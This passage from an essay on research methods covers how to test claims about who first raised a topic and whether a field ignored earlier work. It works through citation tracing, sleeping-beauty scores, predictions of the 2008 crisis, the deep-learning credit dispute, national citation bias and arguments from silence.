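Another economist, Steve Keen, made a similar complaint when a blogger searched journals for his warnings. In a reply printed in Fabius Maximus' *More debate about who predicted the Great Recession, and lessons learned* (2014), Keen said that publication lags make journals the wrong place to look. That is a fair point, but if an outsider's talks and blog posts count, so do those of the field's members. Conference reports can matter a good deal in such disputes, as with the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi's early report of low ozone over Antarctica.

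Recollections are the weakest evidence, even when they come with exact dates. People remember the guess that came true, and so do their admirers.

### Tracing an idea back through the literature

The oldest method is to follow references backward. The researcher starts with a recent paper that is plainly about the topic, reads the works it cites for the central idea, and repeats the process with those works until no earlier source is cited for the idea. Reading each work is necessary because a paper may cite an earlier work for a minor detail, or for something the earlier work does not contain.

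A trail of citations can end before it reaches the first work on a topic. *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy* (Marx, Bornmann and colleagues, 2013) describes two reasons, both of which the sociologist Robert Merton identified. Some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing anyone for them, and sometimes people credit a more recent author who had cited the original. Following references backward can fix the second problem, since the recent author's reference leads to the older work, but it can't do much about the first.

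#### Looking for peaks in the years a field cites

Marx and colleagues' own method takes in a whole field's references at once. It has three steps:

1. Collect the field's papers and extract every reference in them.
2. Count how many of the references date from each year, and look for early years that stand out.
3. Find out which publications produced those peaks, and have experts judge whether they really mattered to the field.

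Marx and colleagues find the peaks by comparing the number of references to each year's works with the median for five years: the year itself, the two before and the two after. If a field's papers contain 12, 15, 90, 14 and 11 references to works from five consecutive years, the median is 14, so the middle year is 76 above it. Old peaks are easy to see because so little science dates from the 19th century that one much-cited paper can dominate its year. In recent decades, there are too many papers for any single one to stand out.

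They tried the method on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists first isolated in 2004. They found four sharp early peaks from 23,443 papers that mention graphene in the title or abstract. Three came from chemists' work on graphite and graphite oxide in 1859–60, 1898 and 1958, and the fourth from a 1947 theoretical paper by the physicist Philip Wallace. A specialist review of graphene's history names the same works, which is good evidence that the method finds what experts consider important.

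But the review also names two papers from 1840 by Karl Schafhaeutl, which Marx and colleagues describe as precursors of the 1859 work. Their peaks were weaker, and one of them appeared in a German journal, where fewer people would cite it. Anyone who took the earliest sharp peak as the origin would have dated it about 20 years too late. In a second test, on solar cells, the team set aside peaks at 1806 and 1847 because the papers behind them had too few citations. The method finds the old works that a field cites most, so it may miss the first person to raise a neglected topic, who may have hardly any citations.

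The result also depends on which papers are analyzed. *Revolutions in science* (2022) calls choosing them the most important step, because too many papers on the edge of a topic blur the peaks. If only a field's own papers are analyzed, the peaks show whom that field credits. A critic could repeat the analysis on papers from other fields or countries and compare the two sets of roots.

A peak doesn't prove influence either. In the 2004 papers that announced graphene, the researchers cited nothing older than 1981, and they did not discuss its history until three years later. Graphene researchers began citing the chemists' papers more often two years after the discovery. Marx and colleagues say they cannot determine with their method whether the old papers led to the new work or whether later authors went back to look for precursors.

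#### Searching for a phrase

A researcher can also search digitised books, newspapers and journals for the first use of a phrase, then open each early hit to check its date and wording. This is essential because catalogues sometimes give a journal's founding year as the date of every issue, and software that reads scanned pages can misread words.

As with keyword counts, the earliest papers may predate the name. The early papers behind graphene research are about graphite and graphite oxide, so a search for "graphene" would miss them all. One way around this is to search again using the terms in the oldest relevant paper found so far, then do the same in other languages. Even then, the search establishes only that the idea is at least as old as the oldest text found. An earlier one may still turn up, so "the first known statement" is safer than "the first".

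#### Papers noticed late

Sometimes the early statement is in an ordinary journal and nobody cites it for decades. Bibliometricians (people who study publications statistically) call such a paper a sleeping beauty. Many searches for sleeping beauties use fixed cut-offs. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), for example, sets them for the length of the sleep, the citation rate during it, and the citation rate in the five years that follow. It estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years will become sleeping beauties.

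Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with a single number, the beauty coefficient, or B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. The further the paper stays below that line, and the longer it does so, the higher its score. If c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication and T is the best year, then:

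line(t) = c(0) + (c(T) − c(0)) × t / T

B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = T, of (line(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

Dividing by the year's citations makes early attention count heavily against a paper. The "max" means that a year with no citations is divided by 1, since dividing by zero is impossible. Here is the calculation for an invented paper that peaks in its fifth year:

| Years after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
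|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Straight line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Gap | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Gap ÷ citations (or ÷ 1) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to a B of 23. Ke and colleagues date a paper's awakening to the year when its citation count lies furthest from the line, which here is year 4, just before the jump. A paper whose citations grew along the line would have a B of 0.

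Among the 22 million papers they scored, the top 1% had a B of at least 33. A 1906 paper on adsorption, the way molecules stick to surfaces, had the highest score, 11,600, and its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. The 1958 paper on graphite oxide that Marx and colleagues also found was second, with 10,769.

B scores run continuously from low to very high, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and other papers, so the user has to choose a cutoff, as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out. Very different citation histories can also produce the same score. If a paper has no citations before its peak year T, B equals the number of citations in that year × (T − 1) / 2. A paper with 20 citations in year 10 therefore has a B of 90, as does a paper with 2 citations in year 91.

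The bigger problem in a dispute about neglect is that B measures late citation, which can differ a lot from late awareness. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper that introduced principal component analysis, a method for summarising data with many variables, has a B of 3,978 and an awakening year of 2002. By then, statisticians had been teaching and using the method for decades without citing Pearson much.

The results also depend on the corpus. Three of the 15 highest-scoring papers appeared in *Physical Review*, but they did not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from the American Physical Society's own journals. Most of their citations probably came from elsewhere. Among the top 1,000 papers, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A paper that has been rediscovered may therefore still be overlooked in the field that published it.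 The method also misses the most overlooked papers, those that nobody ever rediscovered, because they have no citation peak to find.

### Searching for everyone who meets fixed criteria

These methods all start from something already known, such as a recent paper, a name or a surge of citations. The alternative is to write down what would count as raising the topic and then look for everyone who did so.

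Bezemer took this approach to the claim that no one had seen the 2008 crisis coming. To get on the list, a forecaster had to meet four criteria:

- The forecaster gave some account of the reasoning behind the forecast.
- The forecast went beyond a fall in property prices and explained how that would lead to a recession.
- The forecaster had made the prediction personally and in public, so that it didn't rest on someone else's word.
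- The prediction came with some indication of timing.

Twelve people qualified, and Bezemer dates most of their warnings to between 2000 and 2006. Any one of these warnings is enough to refute the claim that "no one saw this coming". But they don't show that outsiders did better than the economics profession, because seven of the twelve worked or studied at a university or college, including Robert Shiller of Yale and Nouriel Roubini of New York University.

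Bezemer's written criteria let readers check whom he included, and some of his decisions are debatable. Several of the early quotations come from later sources. His evidence that Keen saw the crisis approaching in December 2005 is an article Keen wrote in November 2008, although Bezemer also cites a warning from 2006. He takes a 2001 prediction by the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer from a 2007 obituary, and remarks that the Danish economist Jakob Madsen made from 2003 to 2005 from a newspaper round-up printed in December 2008. All of these may be accurate, but somebody chose them after the crisis had begun, which the third criterion should have guarded against.

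The timing rule was a bigger problem. The stockbroker Peter Schiff met it by saying that the housing bubble would soon burst. Bezemer excluded Raghuram Rajan and Claudio Borio because neither said when trouble might come. But Rajan had argued in 2005 that bad incentives in financial markets endangered the economy. Borio, who worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had written in 2004 that the growth of markets in tradable assets might make funding crises more likely, since banks could not count on selling assets when they needed cash.

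That is close to what happened. *Why can't economists predict financial crises?*, a later post by Smith, quotes Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the crisis. Bernanke said that officials had known house prices were high, but that nobody had anticipated a run on the financial system. Borio may therefore have a better claim on the mechanism than several of the twelve. He was also an insider, so leaving him out makes the outsiders look more alone than they were.

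#### The warnings that came to nothing

Critics usually object that lists like Bezemer's leave out warnings of crises that never came, including earlier ones from the people on the list. Smith reports that Keen was predicting an imminent global recession as early as 1995 and lost a well-known bet that Australian house prices would collapse. Rosser notes that Schiff also predicted massive hyperinflation.

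Suppose that 10 out of 100 forecasters predict a crash every year, while the other 90 do so only on strong evidence, which lets each of them foresee one crash in ten. When a crash comes, about 19 forecasters will have predicted it, and 10 of them predict one every year. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) similarly finds, using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economic forecasters, that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

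Bezemer anticipated the objection that even a stopped clock is right twice a day. He wrote that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, whereas his twelve forecasters all paid attention to debt and to the difference between financial wealth and real assets. This test is reasonable but not strong, because people who share a theory can also share a habit of pessimism. The only way to find out whether they did is to look at everyone who held the theory and count how often they were wrong. The common theory is also rather loose. For example, Fred Harrison, a British commentator on the list, based his forecast on an 18-year cycle in land prices.

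False alarms are hard to count because a warning that people heed may prevent the event and then look mistaken. De Scheemaekere, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2014) argue that economists' samples of crises leave out the ones that people prevented.

Keen's failed predictions count heavily against using his record as a reason to trust his economics. They matter much less to whether he raised the danger in public before 2008, because a dated warning is evidence of that even if it was a lucky guess.

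#### Starting from the sources

Hindmoor and McConnell (2014), in *Who saw it coming?*, instead chose the places where a warning about British banks ought to have appeared and checked whether one had. Their sources included speeches by the Chancellor of the Exchequer and Bank of England officials, regulators' reports, newspaper editorials, banks' annual reports, credit ratings, share prices, parliamentary questions and the work of academic economists. They found that few people inside or outside government had recognised serious weaknesses in the financial system before the bank Northern Rock collapsed in September 2007.

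This design includes the people who said nothing, so unlike Bezemer's list of successes, it can support a statement such as "hardly anyone in this group warned". The two results are compatible, since twelve people across several countries are still very few.

Its weakness is its choice of sources. Harrison published his forecast in a book, but the listed sources don't include books by independent commentators. Most of the sources are also official or established, and people may have had reasons to keep their doubts out of them. Private records, such as the transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings, can show doubts that people didn't express publicly.

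For a claim about AI safety, a combination would probably work best. The critic would choose the sources in advance, from inside and outside the field, and record every warning about any risk over a fixed period, including those that now look silly. The critic would check who had mentioned the disputed topic, and when, only after finishing that record.

### The case against precursors

Many historians of science distrust the search for firsts. Alexandre Koyré pointed out that nobody thinks of himself as someone else's forerunner. Georges Canguilhem argued in the 1960s that calling a thinker a precursor removes an idea from the problems it was meant to solve and places it in a later science that its author knew nothing about. Because we already know the modern idea, we notice the sentence that resembles it and pass over the surrounding pages that don't.

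It would be absurd, for example, to say that Benjamin Brodie raised the topic of graphene, even though chemists now use methods that descend from his. His 1859 paper is about the atomic weight of graphite, and he was not trying to make a new material.

The objection is strong against vague resemblances, which anyone can find by reading enough old books. It is weaker when the earlier text contains something definite, such as the same equation, procedure or causal chain. Wallace's 1947 calculation describes how electrons behave in a single layer of carbon, whether or not he expected anyone to make one. The objection also applies more to claims about influence than to claims about dates, since an author can be first without influencing anyone.

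The critic can ask what the author was trying to show, and whether the author drew the conclusion that now seems important or left it to later readers. The critic can also give the old text to a specialist who doesn't know which later idea it is supposed to anticipate. If the specialist describes that idea unprompted, the critic is less likely to be reading it into the text with hindsight.

### Who started deep learning?

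The best-known priority dispute in AI concerns deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Histories of the field often centre on Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped to invent a widely used type of network, has argued for years that the three receive credit for other people's ideas. He made this case in a 2015 critique of a review article they wrote, and at greater length in his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022).

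Three of his examples come from outside the North American centres of the field:

- Alexey Ivakhnenko, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method for training networks with several layers in 1965, together with Valentin Lapa. By 1971 he had described one with eight layers.
- Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki contains the procedure now called backpropagation, which works backward through a calculation to find how much each part contributed to the final error.
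- Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, introduced a network for recognising images in 1979. Its layout is the basis of the convolutional networks that later transformed computer vision.

Hinton answered in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that his co-author David Rumelhart had arrived at it independently, after people in other fields, and that they had not known the history when they published in 1986. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could make networks learn useful internal representations, which he said was why people took it up. The review that Schmidhuber criticised says that several groups discovered the training method independently in the 1970s and 1980s. It also traces convolutional networks to Fukushima, but says his version lacked backpropagation.

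Much of the dispute between Schmidhuber and Hinton comes from using "first" in different senses. Schmidhuber mostly means the first publication of a method, and his dates for that are sound. Hinton means the first work to demonstrate the method convincingly and the first to get other researchers to use it. Both can be right about backpropagation, but a historical review should still include the earlier work if its writers know of it.

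The historians' objection applies to the three to different degrees. Linnainmaa's procedure is mathematically the same as the modern one, so the resemblance is not a product of hindsight. But his thesis is about rounding errors in computer calculations and does not propose training neural networks, which Paul Werbos proposed later. Linnainmaa was therefore first with the method but has no real claim to have raised the topic of deep learning. Ivakhnenko has a much better claim, because he was fitting layered models to data to make predictions, although he trained them one layer at a time, without backpropagation. Fukushima had the modern layout but trained it differently.

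Searching only in English can date a topic too late. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish in 1970 and published the method in English in 1976. Fukushima's first paper appeared in Japanese in 1979, and the English version followed in 1980. An English-only search would still find Ivakhnenko's eight-layer network, which he described in an American engineering journal in 1971.

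## Testing whether earlier work was ignored

Hinton says he and Rumelhart did not know in 1986 that others had already published backpropagation. Critics who accuse a field of ignoring earlier work rarely have a statement like that. They usually have only a reference list that omits the work, and there are several possible reasons for the omission. The later author may never have heard of the work, or may have left it out, perhaps because it seemed weak or because the journal limits references. The author may also have had one of Merton's two reasons, which are crediting a more recent source and thinking the idea too familiar to need a citation.

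Only the first reason fits the claim that the field overlooked the work. The later paper often contains clues to which one applies.

| Reason for the missing citation | Signs in the later paper |
|---|---|
| The author did not know the work | It presents the idea as new, and shares no unusual terms or sources with the earlier work |
| The author knew it and left it out | It cites other work by the same person, thanks that person, or copies a distinctive example |
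| The author learned the idea second hand | It cites a review, a book or a later paper that does cite the earlier work |
| The idea seemed too well known to cite | It uses the idea's standard name without any reference, as many other papers do |

An author who presents an idea as new may still have known the earlier work. Databases lack the reference lists of many papers, so it helps to open the paper itself to see what it cites.

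### Ideas that people name without citing

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often physicists name an idea without citing the paper that introduced it. They applied a topic model to the passages surrounding citations in about 700,000 physics papers, to connect phrases with the works that people cite for them. A phrase counted as the name of a topic only if it referred to that topic more than 95% of the time. "Quantum discord", a measure of how strongly two quantum systems are related, passed this test, while "quantum mechanics" was too general. They counted a hidden citation when a paper used a topic's name but cited none of its founding papers.

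A paper makes a hidden citation when it names a topic without citing the topic's founding paper. Across 343 topics, founding papers had on average about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The chance that a paper naming a topic would also cite a founding paper fell by about 20% over 20 years.

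Many of these authors gave credit indirectly. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined most closely, around 60% of the papers with a hidden citation cited something else that cited the founding paper. The share was negligible among randomly chosen references. For example, physicists who use one method for simulating quantum systems most often cite two books about it instead of the original papers.

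Hidden citations are a poor explanation for why an obscure work went uncited, because they go to famous works. The founding papers averaged 434 ordinary citations, compared with 1.4 for all the physics papers in the data. A paper can receive hidden citations only if researchers have a name for its idea and associate that name with the paper, which isn't the case for a neglected paper.

The idea may still become famous through somebody else's paper. In 79% of cases, the topic's name appeared in neither the title nor the abstract of the founding paper, so it probably came from later researchers. Those researchers also determine which paper the name refers to by choosing which one to cite. If most people cite Rumelhart and Hinton for backpropagation, the method would credit them, not Linnainmaa, when a paper mentions backpropagation without citing them. Adding hidden citations to ordinary ones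 therefore wouldn't correct an existing injustice. Meng and colleagues found no significant bias by country in hidden citations beyond the bias already in ordinary ones.

Sometimes the later paper proves that its author knew of the source even though it doesn't cite it. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) covers 500 biobanks, which are collections of biological samples and health data. Researchers often name a biobank in the abstract or acknowledgements but don't cite the article that describes it. On average, a biobank's reach was 13 times its citation count. Measuring awareness of these biobanks by citations alone would badly underestimate it.

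### Comparing citations with shared subject matter

A single missing reference is hard to interpret, so some researchers look for patterns across millions of papers. In 2022 a team of sociologists published a method called citational lensing, which compares how often one country's researchers cite another's with how similar their subjects are. They applied it to nearly 20 million papers from 1980 to 2012, in about 150 fields. For each field and year, the method has four steps:

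1. Count the citations that each country's papers received from every other country over the next five years.
2. Use the words and phrases in English abstracts to build a profile of what each country's researchers write about.
3. Measure how much each pair of profiles differs.
4. Put citations and similarity on the same scale, then subtract similarity from citations.

The third step uses a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(w) is the share of phrase w in one country's profile and Q(w) its share in another's, then:

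divergence of P from Q = the sum, over all phrases, of P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

The divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose country A's research is split equally between malaria and cancer, while country B's is 90% malaria and 10% cancer. The divergence of A from B is 0.51, and that of B from A is 0.37. The asymmetry is deliberate, because A's cancer researchers will find few counterparts in B, while B's malaria researchers will find plenty in A.

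In the fourth step, the sociologists expressed each figure in standard deviations above or below the average for all pairs of countries, counting a low divergence as high similarity. If one country's citations to another are 0.2 standard deviations above average and their similarity is 0.7 above, the score is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, which means the first country undercites the second. Each country's overall score is the average of its scores from all the citing countries.

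The United States was the most overcited country in every broad area of research. Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan were also overcited, but most countries were undercited. China went from undercited in the 1980s to overcited in the 2000s. The sociologists also compared a core of leading scientific countries (the United States, Canada, Western Europe, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Israel) with the rest, which they call the periphery. The gap widened over the period and was largest in physics and mathematics. In engineering and computing, the share of all countries that were undercited and in the periphery rose from 40% in 2000 to 46% in 2012.

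Citations also followed subject matter less closely when peripheral countries were included. In 2012, a rise of one standard deviation in citations was associated with a rise of 0.31 in similarity among core countries, but only 0.23 among all countries. The figure for all countries had been falling, while the figure for core countries had held steady or risen slightly.

These results fit the complaint that researchers in hubs ignore work from elsewhere, but they don't prove it. Papers from core countries may be better on average, which would also earn them more citations than their subject alone predicts. The sociologists controlled for quality mainly by using only journals that had been in the database since 1980, which is a rough control. They also counted total citations, so a country with more papers will collect more even if each paper is cited no more often. But adjusting for the number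 of papers reduced the variation between countries by only about an eighth, so volume explains little of the pattern.

The scores are also relative. Citations and similarity each average zero across all pairs of countries, so the differences between them must average zero too. If the United States is overcited, other countries must be undercited, even if everyone reads widely. A negative score therefore means that a country gets fewer citations than others whose subjects are equally close to everyone else's, not necessarily that it gets fewer than it deserves.

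The study is also hard to use as evidence about Africa, because in 2012 the countries of Africa and the Middle East, and most of those in South America, were near parity, meaning their citations roughly matched their subject matter. This may be because the restriction to long-established journals removed much of the work that outsiders don't read. The data also end in 2012, before most of the literature on AI safety, so they provide little evidence about that field, and China's rise shows how much a country's position can change in 20 years.

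### Citing one's own country

Researchers may also miss foreign work because they mostly cite people in their own country. The raw share of citations that go to compatriots exaggerates this habit in large countries. An American chemist who ignores nationality when choosing references will still cite many Americans, because Americans write so many papers.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, allow for this by working out what citations would look like in a world without bias. In that world, every country's papers would get citations from each country in proportion to how much that country publishes:

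expected citations from country B to country A = all citations to A × B's share of the world's papers

If A and B are the same country, the expected share of citations from home is the country's share of the world's papers. Home bias is the actual share minus the expected share. Qiu and colleagues calculated it from 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading English-language journals between 2000 and 2021. The table gives their results for four countries. The share of papers was worked out from their figures by subtraction, and the ratio was added for comparison.

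| Country | Share of its citations that come from home | Its share of the world's papers | Home bias (percentage points) | First share ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |

China has by far the largest home bias when the two shares are subtracted, and it comes first in 18 of 20 fields. Dividing the shares instead puts Iran and India well ahead of China. Neither calculation is wrong, so the finding that China is the most home-biased country is less certain.

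Qiu and colleagues then discounted each country's home citations until they matched the expected level, so a Chinese citation to a Chinese paper counted as about a quarter of a citation. This adjustment moved China from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

That correction makes sense if Chinese researchers cite each other too much, but a high home share can also mean that foreigners cite a country too little. Without any bias, a country that publishes 15% of the world's papers would get 15 of every 100 citations from home. If foreign researchers start citing it half as often, its foreign citations fall from 85 to 42.5, and its home share rises to 15 / 57.5, or 26%. The correction would then penalise the country for a home bias of 11 points, even though its own researchers haven't changed how they cite.

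For China, both explanations probably apply. Qiu and colleagues found that in home-biased countries, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to share a topic with the cited article, which suggests that some were made out of courtesy or self-interest. The researchers don't try to identify the cause of the bias.

*Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2025) tests the other explanation in chemistry. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay asked whether American chemists cite Chinese work less than comparable work from elsewhere. They started with 751 of the most productive chemists outside the United States, then matched 6,905 articles led by chemists in China with 9,287 led by chemists in other countries. Matched articles appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and of citations from outside the United States.

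For each article, they used the related-articles tool in PubMed, a large medical database, to list about 12 later American papers on the same topic. On average, 3.2% of the listed papers cited the article. The rate for Chinese-led articles was 0.9 percentage points lower, or 28% lower in relative terms.

Allowing for geographic distance, whether English is spoken in the chemist's country, the chemist's American contacts and differences in specialism did not shrink the discount. Language and access were unlikely explanations anyway, because all the articles were in English and in the same leading journals. The discount was about half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States, although that estimate is imprecise. It was also much smaller when the American paper had an author of the same ethnicity as the chemist. Researchers with Chinese names working outside China faced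 no similar discount, which counts against simple ethnic prejudice. Personal contact may matter because people read the work of those they have met, or because they trust it more.

### Changing only the country of origin

Even careful matching can miss differences in quality. An experimenter can remove these differences by showing people the same abstract with different countries in the byline.

Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, searched for randomised studies of this kind and found only three. They rated one as much more reliable than the others, a 2017 experiment on clinicians in England. (One of the review's authors had led that experiment, so the rating isn't independent.)

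The clinicians rated four real abstracts, on treatments for tuberculosis, HIV, high cholesterol and drug addiction. The experimenters attributed each to a university in a rich country (Harvard or Freiburg) or a poor one (Addis Ababa in Ethiopia or Mzuzu in Malawi). Four weeks later, the same clinicians rated the same abstracts with the attributions switched. They believed the study was a survey on speed-reading, and only three noticed the change. Of the 551 who completed the first round, 347 completed both.

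| Rating, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Average advantage of a rich-country byline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 1.35 | −0.06 to 2.76 |
| Relevance to the reader | 4.50 | 3.16 to 5.83 |
| Likelihood of recommending it to a colleague | 3.05 | 1.77 to 4.33 |

Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, describes the fall in the last two ratings as around 25%. Smith, a former editor of the medical journal *BMJ*, was summarising the experiment for a general audience. The figure seems far too high, because a difference of 4.5 points would be 25% only if the typical score were about 18 out of 100. As a useful check, some abstracts carried an Oxford byline in both rounds, and Smith reports that their scores didn't change.

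The clinicians barely distinguished between countries when judging the strength of the evidence, but they thought work from poor countries was less relevant to them. This may be partly reasonable, since a reader who sees "Mzuzu" may assume that the patients were in Malawi, where the health service is very different from England's. For a claim of neglect, it hardly matters whether readers thought the work was weak or irrelevant, because a field can miss important work that its members consider sound but only of local interest.

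A larger experiment found little evidence that an author's university or country affects how scientists judge an abstract. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate one abstract each. The byline named a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one in another country, mostly in Southern or Eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia or Africa. The confidence interval for differences in the rating ran from −0.26 to 0.28 points, on a scale from 4 to 20. Nielsen and colleagues also asked whether the scientists would open the full text or accept the abstract for a conference. Across all three measures, two of the 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance, and one favoured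 the less prestigious university.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Nielsen and colleagues mainly asked about quality, and the clinicians also showed little bias on quality. Harvard and Mzuzu also contrast more sharply than two middling universities do. But only about 7% of the scientists Nielsen and colleagues contacted took part, and those most swayed by a famous name may have been less inclined to answer.

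Another of the review's three experiments, the closest to AI research, took place at a 2017 computer science conference. Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable review by 58% for papers from the top 50 universities. It made no detectable difference for papers from the United States, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. Prestige may therefore matter more than country, but the two are hard to separate because most of the top universities are in rich countries.

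All of these experiments give the reader an abstract. Nielsen and colleagues point out that scientists might discard work from less reputable places without reading it, or read it and then cite a better-known source instead, and that their experiment would detect neither. Citation studies cover everything researchers might have read, so they include both kinds of neglect, but they can't isolate the cause. The weak experimental results are therefore consistent with the discount in chemistry. They suggest that if researchers at hubs do ignore good work from elsewhere, they do so mainly before reading it or when choosing what to cite.

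### Checking a single case

None of these studies can show that a field ignored a particular paper. For that, a researcher can adapt the method that Qiu and colleagues used for chemistry:

1. State what the earlier work contributed and when other people could first read it.
2. List later papers in the field that discuss the same point, choosing them by subject and without looking at their references.
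3. Read each one for a direct citation, a mention of the idea by name, or a reference to something that cites the earlier work.
4. Check whether the authors could have read it. Was it in a language they knew, could they get a copy, and did it appear in a journal or at a conference they followed?
5. Find several similar papers from a hub, with the same date, subject and type of publication, and count how often the same later papers cite those.

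The last step is essential because most papers don't cite most related work. At the chemists' rate of 3.2%, the chance that none of 12 related papers cites a given article is 0.968 to the power 12, or 68%. That chance falls below 5% only when there are at least 93 related papers. The calculation assumes that authors choose references independently, but in fact they copy from each other's lists. The rate will also be higher if the researcher lists only papers that make the same specific point. Even so, a dozen papers that don't mention an earlier work are very weak evidence that the field ignored it.

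A test for neglect can mislead if it counts papers published before the field could read the earlier work. Suppose a Brazilian researcher described a risk in Portuguese in 2012, and an English translation appeared in 2019. A critic finds 60 later English-language papers on that risk, one of which cites the Brazilian work. Only 20 of the 60, including the one with the citation, came out after the translation. The papers cite comparable work from a hub 10% of the time, so the critic would expect two citations among those 20, and the probability of one or none is 39%. Counting all 60 would raise the expected number to six and lower the probability to 1.4%, which would look like strong evidence of neglect. The field did fail to notice the work for years, but there is no sign that researchers ignored it once they could read it.

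Choosing fair comparisons is the hardest part. The chemistry study used citations from third countries as a proxy for quality. This would be a mistake for a work that everyone had neglected, because the work would be matched with hub papers that nobody cited either, and the comparison would not show the neglect. It is better to have specialists rate the papers with names and institutions removed, as in the experiments. An early warning in a newsletter also needs to be compared with newsletters from the hub, not with conference papers.

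Searching for related papers also misses many citations of the earlier work. Only 14% of the American papers that cited the chemists' articles were on Qiu and colleagues' list of related work. The rest may have cited an article for a method or a passing remark. So the critic should search separately for every citation. In AI safety, that includes links in forum posts. Safety and ethics specialists seldom write papers together, so it also helps to record which group each citation comes from.

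How the critic found the case also matters. Someone who looks through 100 works from outside the hubs should expect one or two to fall below the 1.4% mark by chance, and those are the ones that get written about as neglected. Checking all 100, or a random sample of them, avoids this selection bias. If the outside works as a group still get far fewer citations than their matches, and the later authors could have read them, then those authors either never came across the works or read them and left them out, and reference lists seldom show which.

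## Finding out what researchers knew but did not publish

The best evidence that researchers knew of something they never published is a private document from the time. Such documents are rare, so people often infer from the lack of any record that nobody in the field had noticed the topic. Historians call this an argument from silence, and many distrust it. The argument is stronger when researchers who knew about the topic would have been likely to leave a record.

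### When silence is evidence

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) examines two famous silences. In a Sherlock Holmes story, a stable dog does not bark when someone takes a racehorse at night, and Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor. The inference is good because such dogs nearly always bark at strangers. Paul, the early Christian missionary, wrote little in his letters about the life of Jesus. His silence is much weaker evidence that he knew little about it, because he was writing to congregations about their own disputes, and they may have heard the story already.

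Historians usually accept an argument from silence only if the writer was in a position to know the fact, meant to give a full account, and would have thought the fact worth including. Most historians believe Marco Polo went to China even though he never mentions the Great Wall. Researchers rarely mean to give a full account in a paper. Someone writing on reward hacking has no reason to list every other risk they know of, so leaving out deskilling is poor evidence that they didn't know about it. Its omission from a survey meant to cover all the risks of AI is better evidence.

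The argument can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that a field whose members knew of the topic would have left a record that the search would find. If the field was aware, the probability of finding nothing is 1 − p. If it was unaware, finding nothing is certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

odds that the field was unaware, after the search = odds before the search × 1 / (1 − p)

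If p = 0.9, silence multiplies the odds by 10, so someone who started at even odds should end at 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If p = 0.2, silence multiplies the odds by only 1.25, so even odds should become 5 to 4, or 56%.

It is easy to set p too high, because a search finds a record only if several things go right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone wrote the idea down, a 70% chance that the document survives somewhere accessible, and a 70% chance that the search finds it. Then p is only 0.39, and finding no record multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Critics are also badly placed to guess p, because someone who has thought about deskilling for years may find it hard to imagine knowing of the problem and not writing about it.

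*When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* (Brewer, 2024) describes the usual view that missing evidence counts when finding it was highly likely. Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even though they seldom have good reason to expect any. The usual view can accommodate part of this objection, because many weak pieces of missing evidence can together be strong. If ten independent sources each had a 20% chance of mentioning a topic, the chance that all ten would omit it is 11%, so their combined silence multiplies the odds that the field overlooked it by about nine. But sources within one field are rarely independent. If a taboo or a confidentiality rule kept the topic out of one source, it probably kept it out of the others too, and all ten omissions together are then only slightly stronger evidence than a single one.

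### The Federal Reserve before 2008

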